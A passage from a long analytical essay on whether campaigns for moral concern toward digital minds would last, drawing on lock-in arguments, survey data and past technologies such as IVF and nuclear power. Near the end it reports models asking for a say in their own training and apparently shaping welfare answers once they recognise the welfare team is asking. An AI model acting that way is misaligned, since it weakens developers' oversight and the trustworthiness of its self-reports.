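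These technologies would end cohort replacement and imperfect teaching, which are two of the main ways that moral changes fade and that societies improve. MacAskill worries that parents or designers could entrench the moral mistakes of their time.

If lock-in is coming, a moral change only has to last until then. Suppose the chance of lock-in is the same each year, *h*, and that it fixes whatever difference is left. On average, the difference it fixes is:

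*D*₀ × *h* / (*h* + *λ*)

With a 10-point start and a retention rate of 0.7, the expected shift remaining at lock-in is 4.6 points if the chance of lock-in is 1 per cent a year, and 0.8 points if it is 0.1 per cent. An advocate who expects lock-in soon can therefore accept substantial fading.

But lock-in would preserve the values of whoever had power at the time, who might not share the public's. A 4.6-point lead in the polls could sway a democracy but have no effect on a dictator. Even if lock-in is likely, any one campaign may still have only a tiny chance of affecting its outcome, so the problem of small probabilities remains.

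Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book, adds that values could stop changing either because an immortal power takes over the world and forbids change, or because competition continues until the values that spread best have won. In the second case, today's advocacy will count for little unless the values it spreads also help people compete. The blog Cold Takes, which argues that this century could be the most important in history, treats lock-in as a weak point in that argument.

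### Would people reach the same values anyway?

As Anthis and Paez summarise him, Christiano argues against moral advocacy partly because people's values change when they reflect. If everyone would come to care about digital minds given enough time and information, a campaign today can only make that happen sooner. In MacAskill's terms, the attitude would have high persistence but low contingency, as in the case where Birley caught up with Aston.

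Tomasik doubts that reflection works like this, because organisms have to become more intelligent to survive but no similar pressure pushes them towards any particular values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* also rejects two common reasons for optimism, which are how much people already agree about morality and how much moral progress they have made. Philosophers who have spent their lives on ethics still disagree, which suggests that reflection alone doesn't bring everyone to the same view. People may also never get the chance to reflect. A dictator, for example, need not listen to anyone who disagrees.

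Advocates also have a reason to doubt themselves, because they would do lasting harm if they entrenched a view that they would have abandoned after more reflection. MacAskill said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that we should not lock in present Western values, because we are probably still far from the moral truth. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, an essay about developing advanced AI, also argues against locking in humanity's current moral opinions.

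Anthis and Paez reply that societies have wrongly excluded beings from moral concern far more often than they have wrongly included them. That is probably true, but the historical record is biased in favour of this claim. We count the exclusion of slaves as a mistake because we now include their descendants, whereas few people today would say that we have wronged our ancestors by caring less about their wishes. Campaigners can reduce the risk by teaching people how to think about which beings matter, instead of giving them a finished list.

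### Rivals can campaign too

Christiano's other objection is that competition between values may be zero-sum. If one group spends a million pounds spreading a view and its opponents spend the same spreading the opposite view, opinion may end up where it began. Each group gains by campaigning whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they agreed to stop and spent the money on something they both wanted. In a note he later added to the 2013 essay, Tomasik largely accepts this point but makes an exception for arguments and thought experiments that help people discover what they really care about.

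Baumann, in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* (2017), replies that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites. Nobody campaigns to minimise everyone's welfare, and many people who don't care about animals wouldn't mind if others did. Few people cherish a narrow moral circle the way they cherish a religion. This is a good reply for a movement that asks for little, but people can oppose a movement's demands without rejecting its values. The physiologists of the Research Defence Society, for example, had no general objection to kindness to animals, yet they organised against the anti-vivisectionists. We should expect similar opposition from any company whose profits depend on digital minds having no protection.

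A campaign that only cancels out a rival campaign still makes a difference, because the rival would otherwise have won. Opposing campaigns do waste effort, but one side can't end the waste by giving up alone.

### Waiting for better-informed advocates

Later advocates will know more about which beings are sentient and which arguments work, and their gains will have less time to fade. Suppose that a decisive vote or policy choice is 60 years away. At a retention rate of 0.7, a campaign that gains 10 points today will have 4.9 left by then. If the advocates instead invest the money at 2 per cent a year after inflation, they will have 3.3 times as much to spend just before the decision. If opinion still costs the same to change, that would buy 33 points, nearly seven times as many.

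Greaves and MacAskill take this option seriously. They suggest that a society could fund research first, or set up a fund that pays out when a good opportunity arises, though they note that a future government might misuse the money.

However, the calculation assumes that the first campaign's converts do nothing but slowly lose interest. Baumann points out that converts may recruit others, so the difference they make could grow. To match an investment at 2 per cent a year, that difference would have to grow by 81 per cent each generation, which is possible for a very small movement, but not for long. Converts may also become researchers or officials who influence a decision directly, in which case it doesn't matter if public opinion later reverts.

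A fund also can't replace the people who would spend it. Alice Paul's small party mattered in the 1960s because it still had experienced lobbyists, and someone had to recruit them decades earlier. Early decisions can also open or close off later options. Anthis and Paez suggest campaigning for the legal personhood of animals, which might help few animals at first but could serve as a precedent for artificial minds. Because nobody knows when the decisive moment will come, it seems sensible to start a small movement now and keep some money for later.

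### When a minority is enough

Advocates may not need most people to agree with them. Baumann notes that many countries require farmers to stun animals before slaughter, although most people give farmed animals little thought. Some of the worst suffering is cheap to prevent, so even a little concern can prevent much of it.

Bargaining could extend this argument. Suppose that 10 per cent of people care strongly about digital minds and control 10 per cent of the world's resources, that everyone else is indifferent, and that treating digital minds well would take 1 per cent of all resources. The minority could provide that with a tenth of what it has. Converting the other 90 per cent would then add very little.

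However, this works only if the minority has something to trade and the others keep the bargain. American vegetarians have not managed to buy an end to factory farming, partly because it would cost far more than they could pay and nobody could sell it to them. Bargaining also allows threats, which Forethought treats as a separate problem. Someone could extract concessions from people who care about digital minds by threatening to make those minds suffer.

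The minority also has to survive until the bargain. If nobody would have held the view without the campaign, and the 10 per cent fades at a retention rate of 0.7, it will fall to 1 per cent in about 190 years. If its resources shrink with it, paying the same cost will then take all of them. But in Bisin and Verdier's model of families, parents in a small minority try harder to pass on their values, so a committed tenth of the population might be easier to keep for two centuries than a casual majority.

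## Whether opinions about a technology survive its arrival

People who tell pollsters how we should treat digital minds are judging something they have probably never encountered. If such minds arrive, they may look nothing like what those people imagined. By contrast, the people who signed petitions against the slave trade knew that slave ships existed, and most Victorians had seen someone beat a horse.

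Pollsters began asking about other technologies before most people had any experience of them, and have continued since. Some early opinions disappeared almost at once, while others have lasted for decades.

### Answers made up on the spot

In 1978 the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about the fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975, and about a third gave an opinion.

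Philip Converse, another political scientist, called answers like these non-attitudes. He studied a panel of Americans who answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. People changed sides so often, and with so little pattern, that Converse thought fewer than a fifth had a real and stable opinion and the rest answered as if tossing a coin.

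If a share *s* of people have firm opinions and everyone else tosses a coin, the share who give the same answer twice is:

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2

If 20 per cent of people have settled opinions on a yes-or-no question (*s* = 0.2) and the rest answer by tossing a coin, 60 per cent will give the same answer when asked again. This makes their opinions look more settled than they are. The national average also hardly moves, because the random answers cancel out. A steady poll result is therefore poor evidence that respondents have made up their minds.

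*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) argues that most people are torn on most political issues and answer survey questions from whatever considerations come to mind first. On this view, a news story can change people's answers without changing their values, by bringing a different consideration to mind. Other researchers attribute much of the instability in survey answers to vague questions, but wording can't explain all of it, because politicians and activists answer the same questions far more consistently than the public does.

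Psychologists have found that attitudes tend to last longer when people think the subject is important and know a lot about it. Direct experience also seems to make attitudes stronger. During a housing shortage at Cornell University in the 1970s, Dennis Regan and Russell Fazio compared students who had to sleep in makeshift beds with students who had only heard about the problem. The two groups had similar opinions, but those with first-hand experience were more likely to act on theirs. This is evidence about behaviour, not about how long attitudes last. Still, people can't have direct experience of a technology that doesn't exist yet, and they usually know little about it.

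### Test-tube babies

Public hostility to in vitro fertilisation (IVF) appears to have collapsed once the technology arrived. In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb. According to Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*, a majority of Americans in a 1969 Harris poll thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". PBS's documentary *Test Tube Babies* recounts that some people feared the method would damage chromosomes and create monsters, and that federal agencies quietly stopped funding the research.

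Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in England on 25 July 1978. In a Gallup poll less than two weeks later, 60 per cent of Americans favoured the procedure and 27 per cent opposed it. The poll appears in an appendix to the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), which advised the US government on whether to fund such research.

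But the two polls asked different questions. Gallup asked people to choose between saying that the operation was "not natural" and saying that it would let a husband and wife have a child when they otherwise couldn't. Someone could have thought it against God's will in 1969 and still picked the second answer in 1978. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns for limits on genetic technologies, recalls the first reaction to Louise Brown as joy and hope, and accuses some people of rewriting that history now that the public opposes cloning and "designer babies". The sociologist Bernard Barber told the Ethics Advisory Board that concern about IVF before 1978 had stayed within small, knowledgeable elites. Most people were probably not firmly against IVF in 1969, because they had hardly thought about it.

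Many people were also still making up their minds about it in August 1978. Harris interviewed 1,501 American women in the same week as Gallup's poll. Only 52 per cent approved of the procedure, but 85 per cent said it should be available to married couples who couldn't otherwise have children. So at least 33 per cent would have allowed it without saying they approved of it. Yet 63 per cent wanted to prohibit it until further tests showed whether it caused birth defects. Support also depended on marital status, as only 22 per cent would have let single women who couldn't have children use it.

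Approval might have been much lower if the baby had been ill. *A Baby Named Louise*, a history of the medical ethics of that summer, reports that doctors ran more than 60 tests on her in her first days. Her parents' newspaper contract promised the full fee only if she was not "significantly malformed".

The press may have helped too. Dow (2018), in *‘Now She’s Just an Ordinary Baby’*, collected more than 140 articles from British national newspapers and found that journalists treated the birth mainly as a human-interest story about a respectable working-class couple and gave little space to the status of the embryo. Dow argues that this coverage contributed to the rapid acceptance of IVF. That is plausible, but Dow did not study how the coverage affected readers.

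### What people accepted and what they didn't

Acceptance has grown since then. In Australia, *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* found that support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77 per cent in 1981 to 86 per cent in 2001. By 2003 more than a million IVF babies had been born worldwide, as Kiefer, in *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*, notes, so many people knew a family that had used it. In the United States, Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* put moral acceptance at 82 per cent in May 2024. Opinion on what happens to spare embryos has hardly changed:

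| Per cent of Americans | August 1978 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure | 60 in favour, 27 opposed | 82 acceptable, 10 wrong |
| Discarding embryos | 45 would allow it, 40 would not (women only) | 49 moral, 43 wrong |

The questions differ between years, so small changes mean little. But supporters of the procedure outnumbered opponents by about two to one at first and eight to one later, while opinion on embryos stayed close to evenly split.

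Cohort replacement could explain part of the growth in support. In 1978, 71 per cent of adults under 30 favoured IVF, compared with 47 per cent of those aged 50 and over. By 2024, those young adults and later cohorts made up nearly the whole adult population. If their support had matched the 1978 level among under-30s, overall support would have risen from 60 to about 71 per cent, half of the actual rise, without anybody changing their mind.

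The embryo question stayed open partly because it involved abortion as well as IVF. The Supreme Court's 1973 ruling in *Roe v. Wade* legalised abortion across the United States, and opponents of abortion then pressed the government to ban embryo research. People who already knew the abortion dispute could use it to take a side on embryos.

Some of the apparent division may also come from people who have no real opinion. AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024) reports that, when given the option, four in ten people said they neither favoured nor opposed a ban on destroying IVF embryos. A quarter favoured a ban and about a third opposed one. Fewer people are undecided about IVF itself. Schaeffer's *IVF access overwhelmingly seen as a good thing in the US* (2024) reports that 70 per cent called access to IVF a good thing, 8 per cent called it a bad thing and 22 per cent were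 unsure.

Acceptance of IVF prevailed when it conflicted with the view that embryos are children. In February 2024, Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that embryos count as children under state law, and clinics there stopped offering IVF. Within weeks, the state's legislators, most of whom opposed abortion, passed a law to protect the clinics.

Acceptance of a technology can fall even after people have lived with it for decades. Americans have had the contraceptive pill since 1960, but the share who think birth control morally acceptable fell from 92 per cent in 2022 to 83 per cent in 2026, according to Good Faith Media's *Gallup Poll Finds Increasingly Restrictive Beliefs on Morality of Several Issues* (2026).

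### Food, reactors and cars

Opinion on genetically modified (GM) food moved in the opposite direction. In the European Union's Eurobarometer surveys, a little over 60 per cent of people said they were worried about GM ingredients in 2005, and 66 per cent in 2010. In 2019 only 27 per cent named them as a concern, but that survey asked people to pick their main worries from a list, so the drop is at least partly due to the different question.

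Some Europeans readily bought GM food when it first went on sale. From 1996 two British supermarket chains sold a GM tomato purée, clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind, and it sold well. Sales fell after newspapers and environmental groups turned against GM food in the late 1990s, and the shops withdrew the purée. European governments then blocked new GM crops for several years and later required strict labelling, which gave shops a reason not to stock GM products. Few Europeans have since been able to find out whether eating GM food would change their minds.

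Americans have lived with nuclear power for more than sixty years and still haven't settled on a view. In polls by CBS News, support for building more nuclear plants fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and to 34 per cent after Chernobyl in 1986. It recovered to 57 per cent by 2008, then dropped to 43 per cent after the Fukushima disaster in 2011.

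Opinion of nuclear energy also changes for reasons other than accidents. Gallup, which asks a different question, found that 62 per cent of Americans favoured nuclear energy in 2010, 44 per cent in 2016 and 61 per cent in 2025. No major accident came just before the 2016 low, and Gallup suggested that low fuel prices had made energy seem less urgent. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close all its reactors, with broad public support. By the time the last three shut in April 2023, Russia had cut off most of its gas, and 59 per cent of Germans in a poll for the broadcaster ARD thought the closure was wrong.

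Opinion on self-driving cars has also shifted after accidents. The American Automobile Association found that 63 per cent of American drivers were afraid to ride in one in late 2017. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the figure rose to 73 per cent. By early 2025 it had fallen to about 61 per cent.

Most of those drivers had never been in a driverless car. San Francisco is a better place to look for the effect of experience, since residents see driverless taxis every day. In polls by GrowSF, a local political group that favours the taxis, support rose from 44 per cent of the city's voters in 2023 to about two thirds in 2025. Polls of voters are more useful here than polls of passengers, because people who are afraid of the cars don't ride in them. But San Francisco is only one city, and one known for its technology companies, so these results may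 not be a good guide to opinion in the rest of the country.

### When information divides people

In Gallup's 1978 poll, 75 per cent of those who could explain IVF correctly supported it, against 53 per cent of those who couldn't. This may be because people come to like a technology as they learn about it. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) calls this idea the familiarity hypothesis and describes an experiment that tested it on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules.

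*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) summarises three experiments. In the first, about 80 per cent of the roughly 1,800 Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 90 per cent had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. The researchers gave some of them the same balanced information about both. Compared with people who got no information, readers who valued individual freedom and social hierarchy were more likely to think the benefits were greater, while readers with egalitarian and communal values were more likely to think the risks were.

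People who already knew about nanotechnology liked it more, but they also tended to hold the values that predicted liking it. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* concludes that those who credit familiarity for the support have confused cause and effect. The same could be true of the IVF poll, where the people who understood the procedure were also better educated.

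Kahan and Rejeski report that the arguments in the second experiment came from invented experts. People tended to side with whichever expert seemed to share their values, whatever position that expert took. When they saw experts like themselves on both sides, their views moved closer together.

The third experiment varied which use of nanotechnology people heard about. Hearing about its use in consumer goods made individualists see more benefits and egalitarians more risks, while hearing about its use to monitor pollution had the opposite effect. The researchers hoped that a story about companies making money by cleaning up the environment would please everyone, but it didn't. Mentioning dangers that nanotechnology might reduce, such as arsenic in drinking water, made people think nanotechnology itself was riskier.

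Kahan and Rejeski warned that nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and GM food. No public fight on that scale followed. The experiments seem to have identified a real way for opinion to split, but something has to make people pay attention first, and they mostly encountered nanotechnology in sunscreens and computer chips.

### When the standard changes

People may change the standard they judge a technology by, as well as their verdict on it. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, points out that new technologies can unsettle the norms we need to decide whether those technologies are desirable. Philosophers call this techno-moral change.

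The contraceptive pill is a standard example of a technology that helped change the moral standard by which some people judged it. One argument against sex before marriage was that it could leave a woman with a child and no husband, and the pill weakened that argument. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and two co-authors examine the pill along with the early pregnancy test and the idea of brain death. They argue that new technologies disrupt morality partly by making people uncertain. Before hospitals had ventilators, for example, doctors rarely had to ask whether a patient whose heart was beating might already be dead.

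It is unclear how often this happens. Frank, Hermann and colleagues say that scholars have not rigorously studied technology's role in moral revolutions. People can also easily give the pill too much credit for changes that feminism, prosperity and declining religion helped to cause.

If Swierstra is right, though, a campaign's effect could disappear without anyone persuading people to change their minds back. Suppose campaigners in Aston had convinced people in 1970 that making babies in a laboratory was wrong because it was unnatural. Thirty years later, their converts might still dislike unnatural things but no longer think of their neighbour's IVF daughter as unnatural. Advocates who tie a new attitude to one picture of a future technology run the same risk. A broader principle, such as concern for anything that can suffer, would probably last longer, although people could still disagree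 about what it covers.

### What predicts survival?

Personal benefit seems to matter most. IVF gave children to people who badly wanted them, and in 1978, 53 per cent of Americans said they would use it if they needed to. The Catholic Church condemned it, but 56 per cent of American Catholics were in favour. Most early GM crops, by contrast, helped farmers control weeds and pests and offered shoppers very little. The tomato purée is an exception, since shoppers saved money on it and gave it up anyway.

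Visible harm clearly changes opinion, as it did after Chernobyl and the Uber crash, but the effect can wear off. Distrust can also last without harm. Many people still distrust GM food, although nobody has shown that eating approved GM food makes people ill.

Organised opponents did much better against GM food and nuclear power than against IVF. They may need a public with little to lose by agreeing with them. In Europe, early laws also helped them by keeping GM products away from people who might have got used to them. Britain legislated on IVF late. According to *Robert Edwards*, a history of the scientist who developed the method with Patrick Steptoe, British institutions engaged seriously with the ethics only after Louise Brown's birth, and Parliament took more than a decade to give its approval. The resulting compromise allowed research on embryos for up to 14 days, a limit that stood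 for more than thirty years while opinion about embryos remained divided.

These famous cases are too few to separate the four influences. None of them has an equivalent of Birley either, so we can't use them to determine how much of any opinion was due to campaigners.

A more important limitation for digital minds is that nearly all the polls asked whether people would accept a product, and people who came to accept it usually got something in return. Concern for a new kind of being requires people to give something up, but surveys about AI sentience seldom mention any such sacrifice.

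The frozen embryo is the closest of these cases to a new kind of being. In 2024, 82 per cent of Americans thought IVF morally acceptable and 43 per cent thought it wrong to destroy the embryos it creates, so at least 25 per cent held both views. The views don't contradict each other, because IVF is possible without destroying embryos. But clinics commonly discard the embryos they don't use, so people who hold both views accept a procedure that often leads to something they consider wrong. People who think it wrong to mistreat digital minds might likewise go on using them.

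## How long attitudes toward digital minds would have to last

Concern for digital minds can help them only if people still feel it when such minds exist. The effect of a campaign that begins now might have to last four years or a hundred. Some people think digital minds already exist, and others think they never will.

### When digital minds might arrive

Caviola and Saad asked their 67 experts how likely it was that a computer system would exist with a capacity for wellbeing at least roughly as great as a typical human's. The median answers were 20 per cent by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050, 65 per cent by 2100 and 73 per cent at any time. On those figures, if digital minds arrive this century, the chance that they arrive by 2050, less than a generation from now, is roughly three in four. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably included too many people who consider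 digital minds likely or important.

A broader group gave similar dates. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. The median researcher put the chance that AI had subjective experience at 1 per cent at the time of the survey, 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100. The public's medians for the same dates were 5, 30 and 60 per cent. Individual answers varied greatly. The median estimate of the chance that AI would never have subjective experience was 25 per cent among the public and 10 per cent among researchers.

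Few specialists think conscious AI exists today. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) describes a survey of 247 people whom Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers recruited through two consciousness conferences. Asked which groups have some conscious members, 6 per cent chose current AI systems and 39 per cent chose future ones. The question had no option for unsure respondents, so the rest did not all think conscious AI impossible.

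But Berg (2025), in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, argues that we can no longer dismiss the possibility that the most advanced systems are already conscious. In 2026, the biologist Richard Dawkins went further and declared Anthropic's model Claude conscious after talking with it for three days. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called this "very likely wrong", according to *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*, a newsletter on digital minds by Will, Mitch and colleagues. Seth's paper, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, treats real artificial consciousness as a remote prospect.

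People may never agree on when digital minds arrived. In *AI & Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2025) expects companies to build thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is disputed before scientists can say whether any of them is conscious. People's attitudes would then be tested when systems seem conscious, which could be much earlier than the dates experts give.

### What Americans think now

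The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that wants to widen the moral circle, has surveyed new samples of American adults on the same statements five times since 2021. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) gives the wording and the first results. "Sentient" means able to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (Sentience Institute, 2026) and *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) report the latest figures, from November 2026.

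| Per cent who agree | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Sentient robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect" | 75 | 64 |
| Support for "welfare standards that protect the well-being of sentient robots/AIs" | 59 | 51 |
| "Sentient robots/AIs deserve to be included in the moral circle" | 48 | 37 |
| "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs" | 58 | 69 |

In 2026, 31 per cent supported "granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs" and 85 per cent agreed that "Robots/AIs should be subservient to humans".

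The decline in moral concern is recent. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found that concern was surprisingly high and still rising between 2021 and 2023. The share of Americans who think some existing AI is sentient is now 17 per cent, about the same as in 2021, so the decline does not seem to come from a new view of what AI is. But Gault reports that the share of people who see AI as harmful to humans rose from 69 per cent to more than 82 per cent. Jacy Reese Anthis, one of the researchers, told Gault that AI had stopped being science fiction and become a personal and political issue, with bad publicity about job losses and data centres. That is plausible, but each survey questioned different people, so nobody can check whether those who came to see AI as harmful are the same people who lost concern.

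Support for a ban is harder to interpret, because someone might want one to protect humans or to spare the machines from suffering. In the 2021 survey, caution about developing sentient AI did not correlate with moral consideration for it.

The levels in the table are also less reliable than they look. They exclude people with no opinion, and in 2021 about 17 per cent had none on a typical question about how to treat sentient AI. If the same share had no opinion on the question about respect, the 75 per cent who agreed were about 62 per cent of all adults. The levels also depend on how researchers recruit people. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, gave the survey to two samples in late 2024. Support for a ban was 66 per cent in the nationally representative sample and 57 per cent among users of Prolific, a website where people sign up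 for research. That gap is nearly as large as the change over five years.

Dreksler and colleagues found much less support for a government ban than the Sentience Institute did, with 31 per cent of the public agreeing and 41 per cent disagreeing. Unlike the Sentience Institute, they offered a neutral answer. Excluding the neutral answers would raise support only to 43 per cent, so the rest of the gap must come from the wording, the other questions or the people who took part. Many of these opinions may be what Converse called non-attitudes. The trend is more reliable than any single percentage because the wording stayed the same.

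### Which mechanism matters when

Over the next few years, most of the adults who hold opinions about digital minds will be people who are adults now. In the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which Pauketat and colleagues cite, 29.3 per cent of adults are aged 18 to 34 and 32.7 per cent are 35 to 54. Each single year of age between 18 and 34 therefore accounts for about 1.7 per cent of adults. If the mix of ages stays the same, and leaving out immigration, that is the share of adults who are new each year. The table combines this with the retention formula for a campaign that gains 10 points today:

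| Years from now | Adults who are new | Points left at *r* = 0.7 | What persistence mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 9.4 | Whether persuaded people stay persuaded |
| 10 | 17% | 8.9 | Whether persuaded people stay persuaded |
| 30 | 50% | 7.0 | What new cohorts learn from families, peers and schools |
| 100 | All | 3.0 | Laws, organisations and traditions as well |

The rate of 0.7 is an assumption. Nobody has measured a retention rate for any attitude toward AI, and the oldest of these surveys is only five years old.

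Generational replacement is too slow to explain much of the recent decline. If the newest adults were 20 points less likely than the people they replaced to say that sentient AI deserves respect, replacement would have lowered the overall share by less than 2 points in five years. The share fell by 11 points, so most of the change must have come from people who were already adults. At *r* = 0.7, a 10-point gain would lose only 0.6 points in the same period. Over the next decade, events will probably change opinion much more than the fading of a campaign's effect will. Events wouldn't necessarily erase that effect, though, because concern could fall equally in Aston and Birley.

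Over thirty years, the outcome comes to depend on new cohorts. Even if no convert reverts, those still alive supply only 5 of the original 10 points. To reach the 7 points in the table, the campaign must also have made the new cohorts 4 points more concerned than they would otherwise have been. Parents are unlikely to pass on that much concern if they never mention the subject at home.

After a century, almost everyone alive today will have died, so the persistence of attitudes will depend more on institutions. Several institutions have already taken a position, mostly against moral concern for AI. *What should AI be to us?* (Ford, 2026) reports that the Associated Press now tells journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand", and that Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical denies that they feel joy or pain. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that legal personhood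 for today's most advanced AI would be unjustified and disastrous. On the other side, Anthropic recently banned abusive behaviour toward its models. *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness* (Naaman and Pasquale, 2026) describes such concerns as part of a larger push for moral and legal protection, which it opposes. Some of these positions will last longer than others, since a company can change its usage policy quickly, whereas Catholics may still cite the encyclical in a hundred years.

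Fading looks manageable if digital minds arrive when the experts expect. A 10-point gain made in 2026 would shrink to 9.5 points by 2030, 8.5 by 2040, 7.5 by 2050 and 4.1 by 2100. But the attitude must also survive the arrival of digital minds, and opinions about earlier technologies sometimes changed quickly when those technologies arrived. The median expert in Caviola and Saad's survey expected digital minds to have as much combined capacity for wellbeing as a billion humans within five years of the first one. People would have to decide how to treat digital minds that were still unfamiliar but already doing valuable work.

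### Children who talk to chatbots

Earlier campaigners asked people to care about beings that rarely spoke to their children. In May 2026, 65 per cent of American adults had used a large language model, the AI behind chatbots, in the past week. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) put the figure at 52 per cent in early 2025 and reported striking growth among parents of children under 18. The research surveyed only adults, but many of those parents' children must be encountering chatbots at home. A child who was ten when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 will turn 18 in 2030, so surveys of adults will soon include people who grew up with it.

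We can only guess whether those children will care more about digital minds. If people form lasting views when young, befriending a chatbot in childhood might produce concern that no later argument could, but using one for homework might equally teach children that it is a tool. Among adults, familiarity has not increased concern so far. Sentience Institute found that people became more likely to see emotions in AI between 2021 and 2023, but less likely again by 2026, although far more people were using AI by then. They also felt less socially connected to it. In the 2021 survey, owning an AI or robotic device did not predict moral consideration for AI, but reading and watching stories and news about AI did. What children hear about chatbots may therefore matter as much as talking to them.

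### Beings that can argue their own case

Enslaved people spoke, wrote and rebelled on their own behalf, which hens can't do. Digital minds could also speak for themselves, and most of the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed expected a sizeable number of them to claim experiences or ask for protection. But a company can train a system to make or deny such claims, so listeners have less reason to believe what it says than they had to believe enslaved people.

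Something like this is already happening. According to Will and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was more willing than the previous model to ask for a say in how the company trains and deploys it. The later Claude Mythos 5 asked people to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the models seem to have learned how to answer questions about their welfare. As evidence, Mowshowitz notes that measurements of emotion inside one model showed markedly more happiness once it recognised that the welfare team was asking. That is a good reason not to treat the answers as testimony, but people may still find them moving, as Dawkins did.

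The effect could also last because a chatbot can repeat its case every day, whereas a canvasser visits once. *Why digital minds could be a big deal*, an essay on their possible effects on society, suggests that developers might train systems to seem worthy of concern because people who care about a system are easier to persuade about other things. There is no good evidence yet that this would produce lasting concern, and it might provoke a backlash from the 85 per cent who want AI to be subservient. If it did work, concern would spread in Birley as well as Aston, and the human campaigners might only have made it start earlier.

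### AI systems as carriers of values

AI systems can also pass on values that people wrote down years earlier. Developers first train a language model on human writing, then train it further to give it a particular character. An argument published today could be in the training text of a model built in 2040, even if its author has lost interest by then, and so could thousands of news stories that followed the Associated Press's rule. Nobody seems to have measured whether advocacy changes later models' output about digital minds, so this is conjecture too.

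There is better evidence that developers can shape a model's character. Will and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers identified 171 patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions and affect its behaviour. The training that followed the model's initial training on human writing had made it calmer and more reflective. Anthropic also sets out the values it wants Claude to have in a document it calls a constitution, which *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* (Caviola, Millership and Saad, 2026) discusses. Campaigners on both sides therefore have a reason to lobby developers. For example, The Cipher Brief's *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) argues that nobody should train AI to act as though it has feelings.

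Bisin and Verdier's model of families can illustrate what a shared artificial teacher might do. Suppose half of all children take their parent's view and the other half used to copy a random adult, but a fifth of that second half, or 10 per cent of all children, now copy a chatbot. If the share of adults holding a view is 10 percentage points higher in Aston than in Birley and both towns use the same chatbot, the gap shrinks to 9 points in a generation, whatever view the chatbot gives, whereas it would have stayed at 10 without the chatbot. Campaigners would do much better by changing the chatbot. In a country where 10 per cent of adults hold the view, 19 per cent of the next generation would hold it if the chatbot always supported it, and 9 per cent if the chatbot always opposed it.

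The proportions are invented, and children may pay less attention to chatbots than the example assumes. The example also assumes that the chatbot's character stays the same for thirty years, but developers replace their models every few months. In that respect, a chatbot is more like a state's school textbooks than a grandparent. It can reach almost everyone, but it teaches the same lessons only as long as whoever controls it wants it to.

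### If there is little time

If digital minds arrive by 2030, about 93 per cent of the adults who respond to them will be people who are already adults, so advocates would hardly need to worry about whether attitudes persist across generations. They could concentrate on developers, legislators and journalists, whose decisions might matter even if the public later lost interest. If lock-in followed soon afterwards, those decisions could matter for much longer.

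But four years is very little time for an attitude to spread, especially when opinion is moving the other way. Suppose that 2 per cent of adults care enough about digital minds to act on it, and that this share grows by 10 per cent a year. It would reach 2.9 per cent in 2030 and about 20 per cent in 2050. A 10-point gain in general sympathy, by contrast, would fade to 7.5 points by 2050. If digital minds arrived later, the delay would therefore help a small movement that can keep recruiting and hurt one that had already persuaded as many people as it could.

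A ban on sentient AI would give advocates more time in the same way. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed leaned slightly towards thinking that a moratorium until 2040 would be good, partly because it would allow more preparation. But people who oppose moral concern for digital minds could also use the extra years, and more of the established institutions have sided with them so far.

Advocates who don't know whether attitudes toward digital minds will matter in 2030 or 2050 can look for work that would be useful in either case. A student who is 20 now will be 24 in 2030, perhaps in a first job at an AI company, and 44 in 2050, perhaps running one. The student would have to keep the view as they age, which is still uncertain, but the view wouldn't have to pass to the next generation.
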